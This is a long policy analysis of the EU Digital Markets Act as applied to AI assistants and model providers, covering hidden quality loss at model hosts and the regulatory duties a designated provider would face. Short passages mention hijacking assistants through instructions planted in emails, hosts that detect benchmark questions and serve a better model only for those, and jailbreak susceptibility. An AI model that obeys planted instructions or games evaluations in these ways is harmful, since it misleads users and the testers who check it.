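The European Commission published draft measures on 27 April 2026 and asked assistant makers and phone manufacturers to comment on them. On its consultation page, *DMA.100220*, it asked whether the measures would work in practice and whether Google could meet the deadlines. The draft listed 13 features. Two are no longer listed, but much of what they covered survives under other headings, including unprompted suggestions and access to Google's apps, such as Gmail and Calendar.

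Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) concludes that the Commission gave Google considerably more leeway in the final text than in the draft. The draft set deadlines in early 2027 and required Google to provide public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Google now has to provide a public version routinely only for the final report on each feature, and for other reports on request.

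The final text also often requires a result where the draft prescribed a technical interface. For instance, the draft would have required Google to create or open a specific interface for registering a wake word, while the decision requires only that developers be able to register one. Outside developers can test a published interface and complain if it does not work as documented. A general duty to make something possible is harder to check, so more of the supervision falls on Commission officials. But it lets Google choose the most efficient design, which may produce better software than a method officials specified a year in advance.

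The certification scheme is the most important change. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take four weeks, so the first assistants could be certified by the end of May, two months before the main deadline.

Independent bodies will take part in the assessments, but Google approves them, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer notes that the five features are among the most valuable to a rival, and that Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps has sometimes blocked harmless ones. Conditions such as being "adequately hardened" against the risks of AI agents are open to dispute, and a rival loses users while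 it argues over what they mean.

### Security on both sides

Both companies have warned of privacy and security risks. Google did so when the Commission opened its proceedings in January 2026. The Commission replies that users choose which assistants to trust, that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies to every assistant, and that a gatekeeper may take protective measures if they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

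Consent and certification protect against different dangers. A dishonest company might offer an assistant to collect people's messages. Certification should catch many such companies, and privacy law can punish those it misses. An attacker might also hijack an honest company's assistant. Consent does little to prevent this, because the user has agreed to let the assistant read email and act in other apps, and the attack arrives in an email. Testing before certification reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

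Gemini and Siri AI face the second danger too. Attackers can exploit any assistant that reads text from strangers, sees private data and acts for its user. Opening the phone to rival assistants adds risk if they are less well protected than the gatekeeper's, and having more assistants on one phone also gives attackers more ways in. But opening the phone could reduce risk for people who switch to a better-protected assistant. The gatekeepers' argument therefore supports testing assistants, including their own, but gives little reason to reserve the functions for one company.

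The list of features that need a certificate does not closely match the risk each one poses. Google may require a certificate for an assistant to dim the screen, but not for it to view what is on the screen with the user's consent. Live access to the microphone and camera seems at least as sensitive as access to the settings menu.

The Commission had been much stricter with Apple. Its 2025 decision on devices such as smartwatches and headphones distinguished protecting the integrity of the operating system, which the DMA allows, from protecting security and privacy in general. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission held that lawmakers had considered and rejected the broader justification, and that a gatekeeper may not decide who benefits from access based on whom it trusts. A certification scheme that examines a developer's reputation and security practices comes close to what that decision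 ruled out.

Wolters Kluwer thinks the likeliest explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones. That would be a sensible reason, since an agent with access to a bank account could take a user's money. It would also support part of Apple's case, because it would justify letting a gatekeeper screen assistants before they read private data or act on it. It would not justify Apple's timetable or limits that apply only to competitors. Under the Android decision, a certified assistant gets access as effective as Gemini's. Apple says its Trusted System Agent would give other assistants the same capabilities as Siri AI, but they would have to go through an intermediary. Equal access would depend on whether Siri AI had to use it too.

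## Whether buyers can see the quality of an AI service

An iPhone owner in the EU can easily find out that Siri AI is missing. A slight decline in an AI service's answers is much harder to notice, because the same question can produce a different answer each time and the person asking often doesn't know the right one. If buyers can see price but not quality, a company that cuts quality saves money and keeps its customers, so price competition can reward the worse product.

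### Two hosts selling the same model

The problem is easiest to study with open models, because many companies sell the same one. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Other companies, called hosts, run the model on their own computers and charge for its use. A host can cut its costs through quantization, storing each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed model needs less memory but may make more mistakes.

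Suppose two hosts sell an open model under the same name. Host A runs the original weights, and host B runs a compressed version. All amounts are in euros per million tokens.

| | Host A (original) | Host B (compressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the host | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Price | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Value to the buyer | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Buyer's gain | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A buyer who knew all this would choose host A, but one who assumes the two products are identical chooses host B because it is cheaper. Host A would earn nothing if it matched B's price, so it has to compress its model too or lose its customers. Buyers end up with the compressed version, although the original is worth €0.20 more to them and costs only €0.15 more to run. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 for used cars, whose sellers know about faults that buyers don't.

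How much quality buyers lose depends on how far hosts compress the model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that engineers from 15 organisations tested a Swiss open model before its release and found that 8-bit compression barely reduced its quality. Stronger compression can do more damage. In a programming test by Paul Gauthier, reported in Willison's *Quantization matters*, a 4-bit version of a Qwen model scored 53.4%, compared with 71.4% for the original.

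*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 offers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at prices from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens. Six of the offers were 8-bit or "turbo" versions. On average, these scored 5.5 points lower than the others on one set of maths problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a harder competition. These figures call for caution because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the paper gives the widest gap on it as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. OpenAI also published the model with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format, so compression by the hosts may not explain the difference.

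Buyers could run such tests themselves, but chance makes small differences hard to detect. A buyer needs to ask each host about 900 questions to tell one that answers 85% correctly from one that answers 80% correctly. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) concludes that even many published accuracy losses from compression are smaller than the random variation in the benchmarks.

### Testing what a host serves

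A more sensitive check compares the text of the answers, regardless of whether they are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent a host 20 to 25 prompts about ten times each, and sent the same prompts to their own copy of the published weights. Their test flags a host if its answers differ from the copy's answers by more than the copy's answers differ from one another.

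In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 offerings of Meta's Llama models from nine companies, and 11 failed. Perplexity failed every test, and some hosts' answers differed from the original model's as much as a different model's would. Only two companies had disclosed techniques that could change the answers. One was Together AI, which passed all its tests and was co-founded by Liang, one of the researchers. The researchers say they did not share the work with any host before publication.

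A host can fail without giving worse answers, since the size of the mismatch was only moderately related to differences in programming scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction. Three of the five hosts it checked for a small Llama model diverged more from the reference, but a harmless difference in how a host formats a conversation can also cause divergence.

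In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten companies that resell closed models, whose weights only the developer has. They trained a program to recognise models by features of their answers, such as the number of reasoning steps. It correctly identified 97% of GPT-5's answers when they came directly from OpenAI. Nine of the resellers offered GPT-5. The program recognised GPT-5 in at least 89% of the answers from five of them, but in only 48%, 35% and 13% of the answers from three others. Most of the ten resellers billed correctly for another model, GPT-4o, but one charged 62.8% more than its published prices implied. Lin and colleagues found no disclosure of any of these practices.

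Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three of them on eight models each. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked like those of a different model. The model that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

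These failure rates do not describe the whole market, because unofficial resellers are probably the worst part of it and the Llama results are more than two years old. But a buyer of GPT-5 who received GLM-4-9B would have struggled to notice from ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a reseller whose GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. The two models score almost the same on graduate-level science questions, 44.6% and 42.9%, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition maths.

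### Deliberate swaps, bugs and settings

None of these tests can establish intent, and some of the results are hard to explain as fraud. In four of the 11 mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found, the answers resembled a model that normally costs more than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller has little reason to make that swap on purpose. The largest loss of accuracy occurred without a detected swap. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the test identified the right model every time.

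The software that runs a model can change its answers considerably. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only this software, keeping the weights, settings and hardware the same. One small reasoning model scored from 61.9% to 78.5% on school maths problems. Most differences were much smaller, but the widest is larger than many gaps between competing models.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found widespread differences between other hosts' versions of its models and its own. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the complaints about poor scores to people using the wrong settings. A developer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular free program for hosting models, at first got broken tool calls (requests by the model to use other software), according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Moonshot sells access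 to Kimi itself, so it has an interest in showing that other hosts are worse, but vLLM's account supports Moonshot's explanation.

Legitimate differences between hosts also make cheating harder to detect. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that comparing text can lead to false accusations against an honest provider, and proposes comparing which tools a model chooses. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) considers a host that sends only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. In its main experiments, two older tests never detected this once they were adjusted to tolerate legitimate variation.

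Mei and colleagues' own method first allows for settings that shift all of a host's answers together, then counts the answers that the advertised model would still be unlikely to write. With 200 requests, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, and it wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 7% of the time. It was much worse at detecting some answers from the previous version of the same model. They mixed the answers themselves, so their results don't measure how often real hosts cheat.

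A bug and a model swap can do a buyer the same harm, but they need different remedies. A host will want to fix a bug once someone points it out, but a host that saves money by swapping models will stop only if it expects to lose customers or pay a penalty.

### Published tests

Independent testers can give buyers information that hosts do not. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI services, began scoring hosts by how much of an open model's accuracy they preserve. A score of 100% means the host is as accurate as the tester's own copy of the model. Artificial Analysis lists 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b, and the same task costs up to 10.5 times as much on one host as on another. Buyers can now see which cheap hosts are also accurate.

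OpenRouter, which connects developers to many hosts, goes further and chooses hosts for the buyer. It began sending some requests only to hosts with better records on tool calls (Clark 2025, *Provider Variance*). The newer version, described in OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, reassesses hosts about every five minutes, so a host whose tool calls start failing can lose business before its customers notice.

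Both approaches strengthen quality competition, which always benefits consumers in the model by Qian and colleagues. But that model treats quality as a single number, while buyers see some parts of quality better than others. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that hosts' list prices for open models cluster near the developer's price, while their speed varies widely. Any customer can time an answer, so hosts have a strong reason to be fast, and one way to get faster is to compress the AI model. Competition on speed could therefore reduce accuracy unless buyers can compare accuracy too.

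Published scores are hard to compare because tests differ in design and testers access the model in different ways, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains. A host could also recognise the test questions and use the full model only for those. Testers can counter this by changing their questions often and sending requests that look like ordinary use.

### False claims and degraded service

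Authorities can also punish sellers for claims they cannot support. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The same principle suits hosts well, because a host that sells access under a model's name is making a fairly precise claim that an outsider can check cheaply. The 2024 tests of Llama hosts cost less than a dollar each, and Mei and colleagues' method costs less than 16 cents in fees.

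This remedy works less well when the seller promises little. A host that says nothing about compression may have made no false statement, even though buyers assume they are getting the original model. The French government's chatbot comparison site faces the same uncertainty. *compar:IA* (2026) notes that some hosts may supply compressed versions without explicit disclosure. If hosts had a duty to state the level of compression, those that said nothing would be in breach. Hosts could comply at almost no expense, since they know how they run their models.

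The DMA has no general rule on quality, and Article 13, its ban on degrading service, protects only users who exercise their rights under the law. If an AWS customer started moving its data to another cloud and the AI responses it received became less accurate, that would be a breach, provided the AI service is part of the designated cloud service. But if Amazon compressed the same model for every customer to save money, Article 13 would not apply, because the change would have nothing to do with anyone exercising their rights. The article also does not cover hosts and model providers that are not gatekeepers.

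Even a real breach would be hard to prove without regular testing. The method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin could help, because it can compare any two sets of answers. The Commission could use it to compare the answers that departing customers receive with those that other customers receive, or this month's answers with last month's. The method doesn't require access to the weights, so it would work for closed models.

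### Standards for the most capable models

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that regulators should keep the market open and also set quality standards, because they do not expect competition among the most capable models to be strong enough.

Their reason is that these models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose training a model costs €1 billion and answering requests costs €1 per million tokens. A company that sells a billion of these million-token units has an average cost of €2 per unit. If two companies with similar models split the same sales equally, each has an average cost of €3. Vipra and Korinek add that data, chips and skilled staff are scarce and that early leaders have an advantage. They expect intense competition among less capable models.

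To keep the market open, they want authorities to scrutinise mergers, exclusive deals and very low prices, and to stop a leading provider from extending its power to products built on its model. Their proposed standards cover safety, privacy, reliability, non-discrimination and interoperability. A provider might have to publish test results, limit and report outages, submit to outside audits and accept liability for certain harms. They are more cautious about price caps, which could lead companies to invest too little or let quality fall.

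The monopoly that Korinek and Vipra feared has not emerged. In mid-2023 they considered OpenAI the clear market leader, but three years later Anthropic reported higher quarterly revenue than OpenAI, and Google and Meta also sell advanced models. Their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) describes fierce competition among the leading companies but still warns that the market could tip.

Standards can be justified even in competitive markets. Vipra and Korinek expected the most competition in the part of the market where hosts of open models operate, yet many of these hosts failed the 2024 tests. Having more sellers does not remove a defect that buyers cannot see. Minimum standards could help here, much as regulators' targets for repair times protected telephone customers.

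The main objection to standards is that they raise the cost of entry. If compliance costs €10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with €10 billion in sales, but 10% for one with €100 million. Vipra and Korinek accept that such costs may increase concentration, and leave antitrust authorities to compensate. This answer is not very satisfying, because a law that sets standards would create a problem that another authority has to solve.

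A better approach is to match the standard to the risk and the cost of checking. Supplying the advertised model, or disclosing any changes to it, is cheap even for a small host. Full safety testing is expensive, so governments can require it only for the most capable models. The EU's AI Act similarly sets extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

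Standards can also help newcomers. Buyers who cannot judge quality tend to choose a familiar name, so hidden quality is a barrier to entry. A small company that passes a test buyers trust can compete with a famous one on quality.

### Safety as the part of quality buyers see least

Safety failures are often too rare for a buyer to notice. Suppose an assistant leaks private data in one of every 100,000 conversations. A company that tries it in 1,000 conversations before buying has about a 1% chance of seeing a leak, but would quickly notice slow answers.

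Better information would solve only part of this problem, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't the provider's customers, such as the victims when a model helps a criminal write malicious software. Some buyers also prefer a less cautious model, since safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. Stronger competition of either kind could therefore push spending away from safety and towards capability and speed, much as English hospitals in the 1990s shortened their waiting lists while more heart attack patients died.

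Vipra and Korinek share the worry that competing developers will neglect safety research and release models too soon. But they also see dangers in concentration. A dominant company would have more money to build powerful models quickly and more influence over its regulators, and one faulty model could disrupt many industries at once. They do not think any number of competitors can guarantee safety, so they suggest that regulators could require AI developers to invest in safety research in proportion to the risks of their models, just as banks must hold more capital when they take larger risks.

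Testing only the developer's own version of an open model would not be enough. Pape and colleagues found that changing only the software that runs a model shifted its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) by 8.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found differences in both directions between official services and resellers. Under one kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmful answers through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 in the official version, though a gap between such low scores could be due to chance. A model's safety certificate would therefore be weak evidence about a particular host's version unless someone also tested that version.

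## What each duty would do to a designated AI model provider

The DMA sets hardly any quality standards, so it would affect an AI service mainly by changing what the provider and its rivals gain from improving their products. Because the Commission has not yet designated a company for a chatbot or an AI model, any account of the effects is a prediction based on the wording of the law and experience in other markets.

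Suppose a company sells a chatbot to the public and also sells other businesses access to the model behind it. Shops and travel sites can offer their services inside the chatbot, which also has the company's own shopping tool. Software firms build products on the model, and one sells a legal assistant that competes with the company's own.

### The legal routes

The DMA's duties apply only to the services that the Commission lists when it designates a company. A provider's chatbot and its model access are separate services, and no existing category clearly covers both. LexBlog reports that a group of EU regulators that advises the Commission has asked for clarity on how far the law covers AI services.

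The chatbot could count as a virtual assistant, which the European Parliament and Council defined as software that responds to requests and, based on them, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". According to *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an article from the law firm Hausfeld, lawmakers had products such as Alexa and Siri in mind. Some commentators think ChatGPT and Claude fall outside the definition because they mainly produce answers of their own.

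In Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI in Check*, the competition law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez also concluded in 2024 that chatbots did not yet qualify, assuming that the definition requires some physical effect. The word "or" in the definition suggests that none is required. Chatbots have also changed since then, and ICLE notes that people can now browse for and buy products through apps inside ChatGPT. A chatbot that includes outside shops would probably qualify. But designating chatbots would leave out the software firms, which use the model without the chatbot.

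A chatbot that searches the web could also count as a search engine under the DMA. Search Engine Journal reports that in July the Commission let chatbots with a search function apply for Google's search data, accepting that they can meet the DMA's definition. A company that applied for the data on that basis would struggle to argue later that its chatbot is not a search engine.

The Commission reasoned similarly under the DSA in August, when it called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that this label covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not its conversational part. Under the DMA, the same label would probably leave out model access and help with writing and programming.

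Cloud computing is the existing category most likely to cover model access. Ribera Martínez describes it as access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and a software firm that sends requests to the model uses the provider's computers. But the firm is buying the model's outputs rather than computing power, so the Commission might have to stretch the definition, and the chatbot would still fall outside it.

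A new category for generative AI could cover both products. The Commission would have to run a market investigation, publish a report within 18 months and propose an amendment, which Parliament and Council would have to pass. Kirkwood reports in *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (2025) that Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and her co-authors favour this route. They want Article 5(8) to apply to AI. That article stops a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one core platform service to use another, so it does not help people who must accept an AI product that is not on the list of core platform services.

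Ribera Martínez opposes a new category because most of the duties do not suit standalone AI services. ICLE calls the idea "an erroneous abstraction" because AI is a changing set of technologies with many uses. Lawmakers could partly address that objection by listing a narrower category, such as chatbots or paid access to models.

After a market investigation, the Commission can also extend a duty from one type of listed service to another, for example from search engines to virtual assistants, without proposing a new law. It cannot add a new type of service to the list this way.

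### How the duties compare

The table covers nine duties. The second column matters because several of them apply only to certain types of service.

| Duty | Designation that triggers it | Incentive it changes most | Probable effect on quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before combining personal data, 5(2) | Any | Margin: user data earns the company less | More privacy, slightly less personalisation | High for privacy, low for the rest |
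| No use of business customers' data against them, 6(2) | Any | Customers' fear of the company as a rival | Better outside products | Moderate |
| No favouring of own products, 6(5) | Virtual assistant or search engine | Outside sellers' fear of losing to the company's own products | Better recommendations | Moderate |
| Free switching between services, 6(6) | Any | Ease of leaving | Small improvement | Low |
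| Interoperability, 6(7) | Virtual assistant, perhaps cloud | Free-riding | More features, but less investment if the duty covers the model | Low |
| Data portability for users, 6(9) | Any | Ease of leaving | Improvement | Moderate |
| Data access for business users, 6(10) | Any | Ease of leaving | Improvement | Moderate |
| Sharing search data, 6(11) | Search engine | Free-riding | Slightly better rival search, less privacy | Low |
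| Fair access terms, 6(12) | Search engine or app store | Margin | Depends on the fee the Commission accepts | Low |

### Personal data and training

Under Article 5(2), the company would need users' consent to combine personal data from the chatbot with data from its other services or from other companies' services. It would also need consent to use chatbot data in a service it provides separately, such as its legal assistant. It could still use conversations to improve the chatbot itself.

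This distinction is hard to apply to training because the chatbot and the model access run on the same model, so a training run that improves one also improves the other. If the Commission counted that as using chatbot data in a separate service, the company would need consent for nearly all training on conversations. Users who refused would be fairly safe from pressure, since the company could ask them again only once a year.

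The loss of capability would probably be small. If a quarter of the company's users live in the EU and half of them refuse, it loses an eighth of its conversations, and AI companies already pay experts to create much of their training data. Users would be more likely to notice if the company could no longer use what the chatbot remembers about them in its other products, but that would affect only people who refused, who presumably care more about privacy.

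Ribera Martínez thinks the duty would come too late, because the company would have trained its models before designation. But providers regularly train new models and would process the data again each time, so this limits the duty less than it seems. She also warns that gatekeepers might limit their features in the EU, which is easy to believe after Siri AI. Kirkwood reports that Meta tried another way around the duty at the DMA workshops, arguing that it had either left personal data out of training or altered it so that it no longer counted as personal. Outsiders would find such a claim hard to check.

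### Businesses that depend on the company

Software firms that build on the model may hesitate to invest if the company can watch what they do and copy it. Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data generated by its business users or their customers to compete with those business users. The company would have to keep records of other firms' use of the model away from the teams that develop its own legal assistant.

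Suppose the legal-software firm could spend €1 million on a feature that would earn €1.5 million, or €0.4 million if the company copied it. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance of copying, it expects to earn €950,000 and does not build the feature. If the duty reduces that chance to 20%, the firm expects to earn €1.28 million and builds it. The company loses a source of ideas, so its own legal assistant may improve more slowly. Overall quality should still rise, because the firm's investment depends on the duty, while the company can find ideas elsewhere.

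This protection depends heavily on which services the Commission designates. If it designated only the chatbot, the duty would clearly protect the shops and travel sites inside it. The duty would protect the software firms only if the Commission counted model access as a service the company provides together with the chatbot or in support of it.

Article 6(5) forbids the company to rank its own products above similar ones from other companies. Lawmakers defined ranking to include cases where the user sees only one result, so the rule suits chatbots well. When somebody asks for a hotel or a coding tool, the company may not steer the answer towards its own offer. Ribera Martínez considers such steering a particular danger with generative AI, because it gives a single answer instead of a list that users can compare.

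The rule would be harder to enforce for AI models than for search engines. The model may recommend the company's coding tool because it learned from the company's documentation, without anyone having planned it. A regulator could ask the model the same question several hundred times and compare its recommendations with those of other companies' models. But a difference would not prove favouritism, since the tool might simply be good. The company could also comply by removing its own product from the answers, much as Google removed the link to its maps, but this would make the chatbot less useful.

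The gatekeeper must also apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. This goes somewhat further than the ban on self-preferencing, because it gives an outside shop grounds to complain when the chatbot ranks another outside shop that pays more above it.

Article 6(10) gives business users free, real-time access to the data that they and their customers generate on the service. A shop could see what people asked before they bought from it and improve its product descriptions, although it would get personal data only from customers who agreed. If the Commission designated model access, software firms might also be entitled to records of how long each answer took and which version of the model produced it, although it is uncertain whether the duty covers these records. They would make it easier for firms to notice an unannounced decline in quality and to compare the service with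 another provider's.

Article 6(12), the duty that software firms might want most, requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms only for app stores, search engines and social networks. It does not apply to model access, so it would not regulate the model's price, limits on its use or the notice a firm gets before the provider retires an old version. The collection of outside services in the provider's chatbot might count as an app store. Hausfeld cites a Commission official who said in 2024 that technologies like ChatGPT would come under the DMA if they took the form of search engines or app stores. But the law defines apps as products that run on an operating system, and a service inside a chatbot does so only indirectly.

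If the Commission extended Article 6(12) to model access, the effect on quality would depend on what fee it considered fair. A ban on charging the legal-software firm more than other customers because it competes with the provider would probably encourage investment. A fee close to the cost of answering requests would discourage it, because it would leave little to pay for training.

### Ease of leaving

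Article 6(9) would let users transfer their conversations, files and settings to a rival continuously and free of charge. Suppose a rival's chatbot is worth €4 a month more to a user than their current one, but rebuilding their history and instructions there would take effort they value at €60. Over a year, they would gain only €48 by switching, so they stay. If automatic transfer reduces the effort to €5, they leave unless the designated provider improves its chatbot.

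The duty would also make it easier for users to switch to a cheaper chatbot. Estimates by Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI customers respond only moderately to price in the short run, which makes a gain in quality more likely than a loss. But they studied businesses and developers, and consumers may behave differently.

The duty covers data that the user provides or generates by using the service, so how much it achieves depends on what counts as such data. If the conclusions a chatbot draws about a person do not count, the company has a reason to store what it learns as conclusions. Exports could also lead to some free-riding, because a rival could train on the model's answers in the exported conversations. The rival can already buy such answers, so the extra harm would probably be small.

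Article 6(6) forbids restrictions on switching between the apps and services that people reach through the designated service, which is narrower than a general right to leave the company. For example, a user could replace the company's shopping tool inside the chatbot with somebody else's. Kirkwood suggests that regulators could use the article to unbundle software that a cloud provider sells together, and the same reasoning could apply to extras that the company sells with its model.

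A recital explains that lower prices and better quality do not count as barriers to switching, so the company may still use them to keep users. Article 6(13) covers leaving the company itself and forbids disproportionate conditions for ending a service. Neither duty would change much if users can already cancel easily and the chatbot accepts outside services.

### Opening the assistant and its search data

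If the Commission designated the chatbot as a virtual assistant, Article 6(7) would require the company to provide free interoperability. If the company's own shopping tool can read the chatbot's stored information about a user, start a conversation unprompted or complete a payment, the makers of rival shopping tools could ask for the same. This should give users more features, at some risk to their privacy.

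The cost to the company could be small or very large, depending on whether the model counts as a software feature that it must open. The Android decision requires Google to let other assistants use the AI models that run on the phone. Those models use the phone's chip, so an extra request costs Google almost nothing. The company in the example, however, would have to answer requests on its own computers. If a rival service brought a million users and each user's requests cost €3 a month, free access would cost the company €3 million a month.

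The Commission has to keep its measures proportionate, so it would probably not go that far. But the wording is ambiguous, and investors would have to account for this possibility until the wording was clarified. This makes Article 6(7) the duty most likely to discourage spending on better models, even though a cautious reading would do little harm.

Article 6(11) would apply if the Commission designated the chatbot as a search engine. Its provider would have to offer rival search engines, on fair terms, its data on queries, rankings, clicks and views. The law makes no exception for rivals that are gatekeepers, so Google could ask for the chatbot's data. A rule intended to weaken entrenched companies might then help the strongest of them. In its July decision the Commission let Google charge the largest recipients more. It could let the chatbot's provider do the same, but a higher price would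 matter little to Google.

Privacy would be harder to protect than in ordinary search, because people tell chatbots much more than they type into a search box. Google has to remove unusually long queries from its shared data. A similar filter would remove many of a chatbot's most informative requests, while a looser one would make it easier to identify the people who wrote them. The company would record searches with or without the duty, so having to share them gives it little reason to invest less. If the results on Bing are a guide, rivals would also gain little.

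### Ways to limit or avoid a duty

A company can escape some duties in special circumstances, but never just because a duty would lower quality or investment.

Under Article 6(7), the company may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its assistant, and it has to justify them. The DMA's rules on messaging apps are broader and allow measures to protect "integrity, security and privacy". This difference may matter less for a chatbot than for a phone, because an outside service that plants hidden instructions changes how the assistant behaves, and the company could fairly call that a threat to the assistant's integrity. The company would find it harder to refuse a service merely because it might misuse private data that the user had agreed to share, so privacy law would have to deal with that risk.

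Article 9 lets the Commission suspend a duty if compliance would endanger the economic viability of the company's EU business because of exceptional circumstances beyond its control. AI companies' large losses would be very unlikely to qualify, since they come mostly from spending the companies chose. The Commission aims to decide within three months and reviews any suspension every year.

Article 10 allows exemptions only for public health or public security, grounds that may apply more readily to AI than to other digital services. If outside access to a chatbot's functions helped people attack hospitals or power grids, the Commission could exempt the company from the duty to provide that access, either at the company's request or on its own initiative. In urgent cases, it could do so provisionally. A general warning that AI is dangerous would not be enough, because an exemption has to concern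 a specific duty.

Arguments about quality could still influence how the company carries out a duty. It can ask the Commission for a specification decision, and any measures in that decision must be proportionate. The Commission has to decide within six months of opening proceedings. The company could use such a decision to settle whether the interoperability duty covers the model. Specification decisions apply to the duties in Articles 6 and 7, so they would not normally clarify the consent rules for training in Article 5.

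### Whether to act before the market tips

The timing dispute is about how long regulators can safely wait. The DMA is meant to act before a company becomes too strong to challenge, and ICLE concedes that this logic supports extending the law to new AI companies. But ICLE warns against acting too early, partly because AI models have weaker network effects than social networks or marketplaces, so one person gains little when another starts using the same model. ICLE also thinks that data is becoming more abundant and less decisive.

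Anthropic's rise past OpenAI supports waiting to designate providers, at least for model access. If a regulator had designated only OpenAI in 2023, it would have burdened one competitor in a market that was still changing.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot that brings shops and customers together. More users attract more shops, and more shops make the chatbot more useful, which is the network effect that made marketplaces hard to challenge. ICLE itself describes chatbots as turning into such platforms. The company in the example could therefore be a poor candidate for regulation as a seller of model access but a better one as a chatbot owner.

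As a compromise, the DMA already lets the Commission designate a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one in the near future, and apply a shorter list of duties to it. Of the nine duties in the table, the shorter list includes interoperability, data portability and data access for business users. It leaves out the consent rule, the ban on self-preferencing and the sharing of search data, among others. The Commission may impose only the duties necessary to keep the company from entrenching itself by unfair means.

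A short list of duties can be worth imposing even when the full set is not. As a rough example, suppose users would lose €10 billion if one chatbot took over the market, and the chance of this is one in five. The full set would halve that chance, preventing an expected loss of €1 billion, but would cost users €1.5 billion through slower improvement, so waiting is better. A short list that cut the chance by a third would prevent an expected loss of about €0.67 billion, so it would be worth imposing if it cost €0.5 billion. The full set would be worth imposing only if the chance of a takeover were above 30%. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who disagree about timing mostly disagree about how likely a takeover is.

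The legal procedures are slow, which favours starting early. If the Commission opened a case on a virtual assistant in January 2027 and took as long as it did with cloud services, the duties would apply from about August 2028. Creating a new category would take much longer. The Commission's report could arrive in July 2028, and the original DMA took 39 months from proposal to compliance. At that pace, the duties would apply from October 2031, although a short amendment might pass faster.

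The Commission could open an investigation now and drop it if the market stayed open, because an investigation does not commit it to regulate. It must review each designation at least every three years and can withdraw one when the facts change. A mistaken designation is therefore easier to reverse than a market that has tipped, but users would still have lost the features or improvements that the company withheld or abandoned in the meantime.

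If the Commission waited, competition law would still constrain the companies. The Commission used it in December 2025 to open a case on Google's use of publishers' content in AI answers. Hausfeld reports that Ribera thought parts of the case could have worked under the DMA but considered competition law "much more effective". But competition law is poorly suited to making companies let people move years of conversations to another chatbot, because a company has to build that feature before people want to leave.
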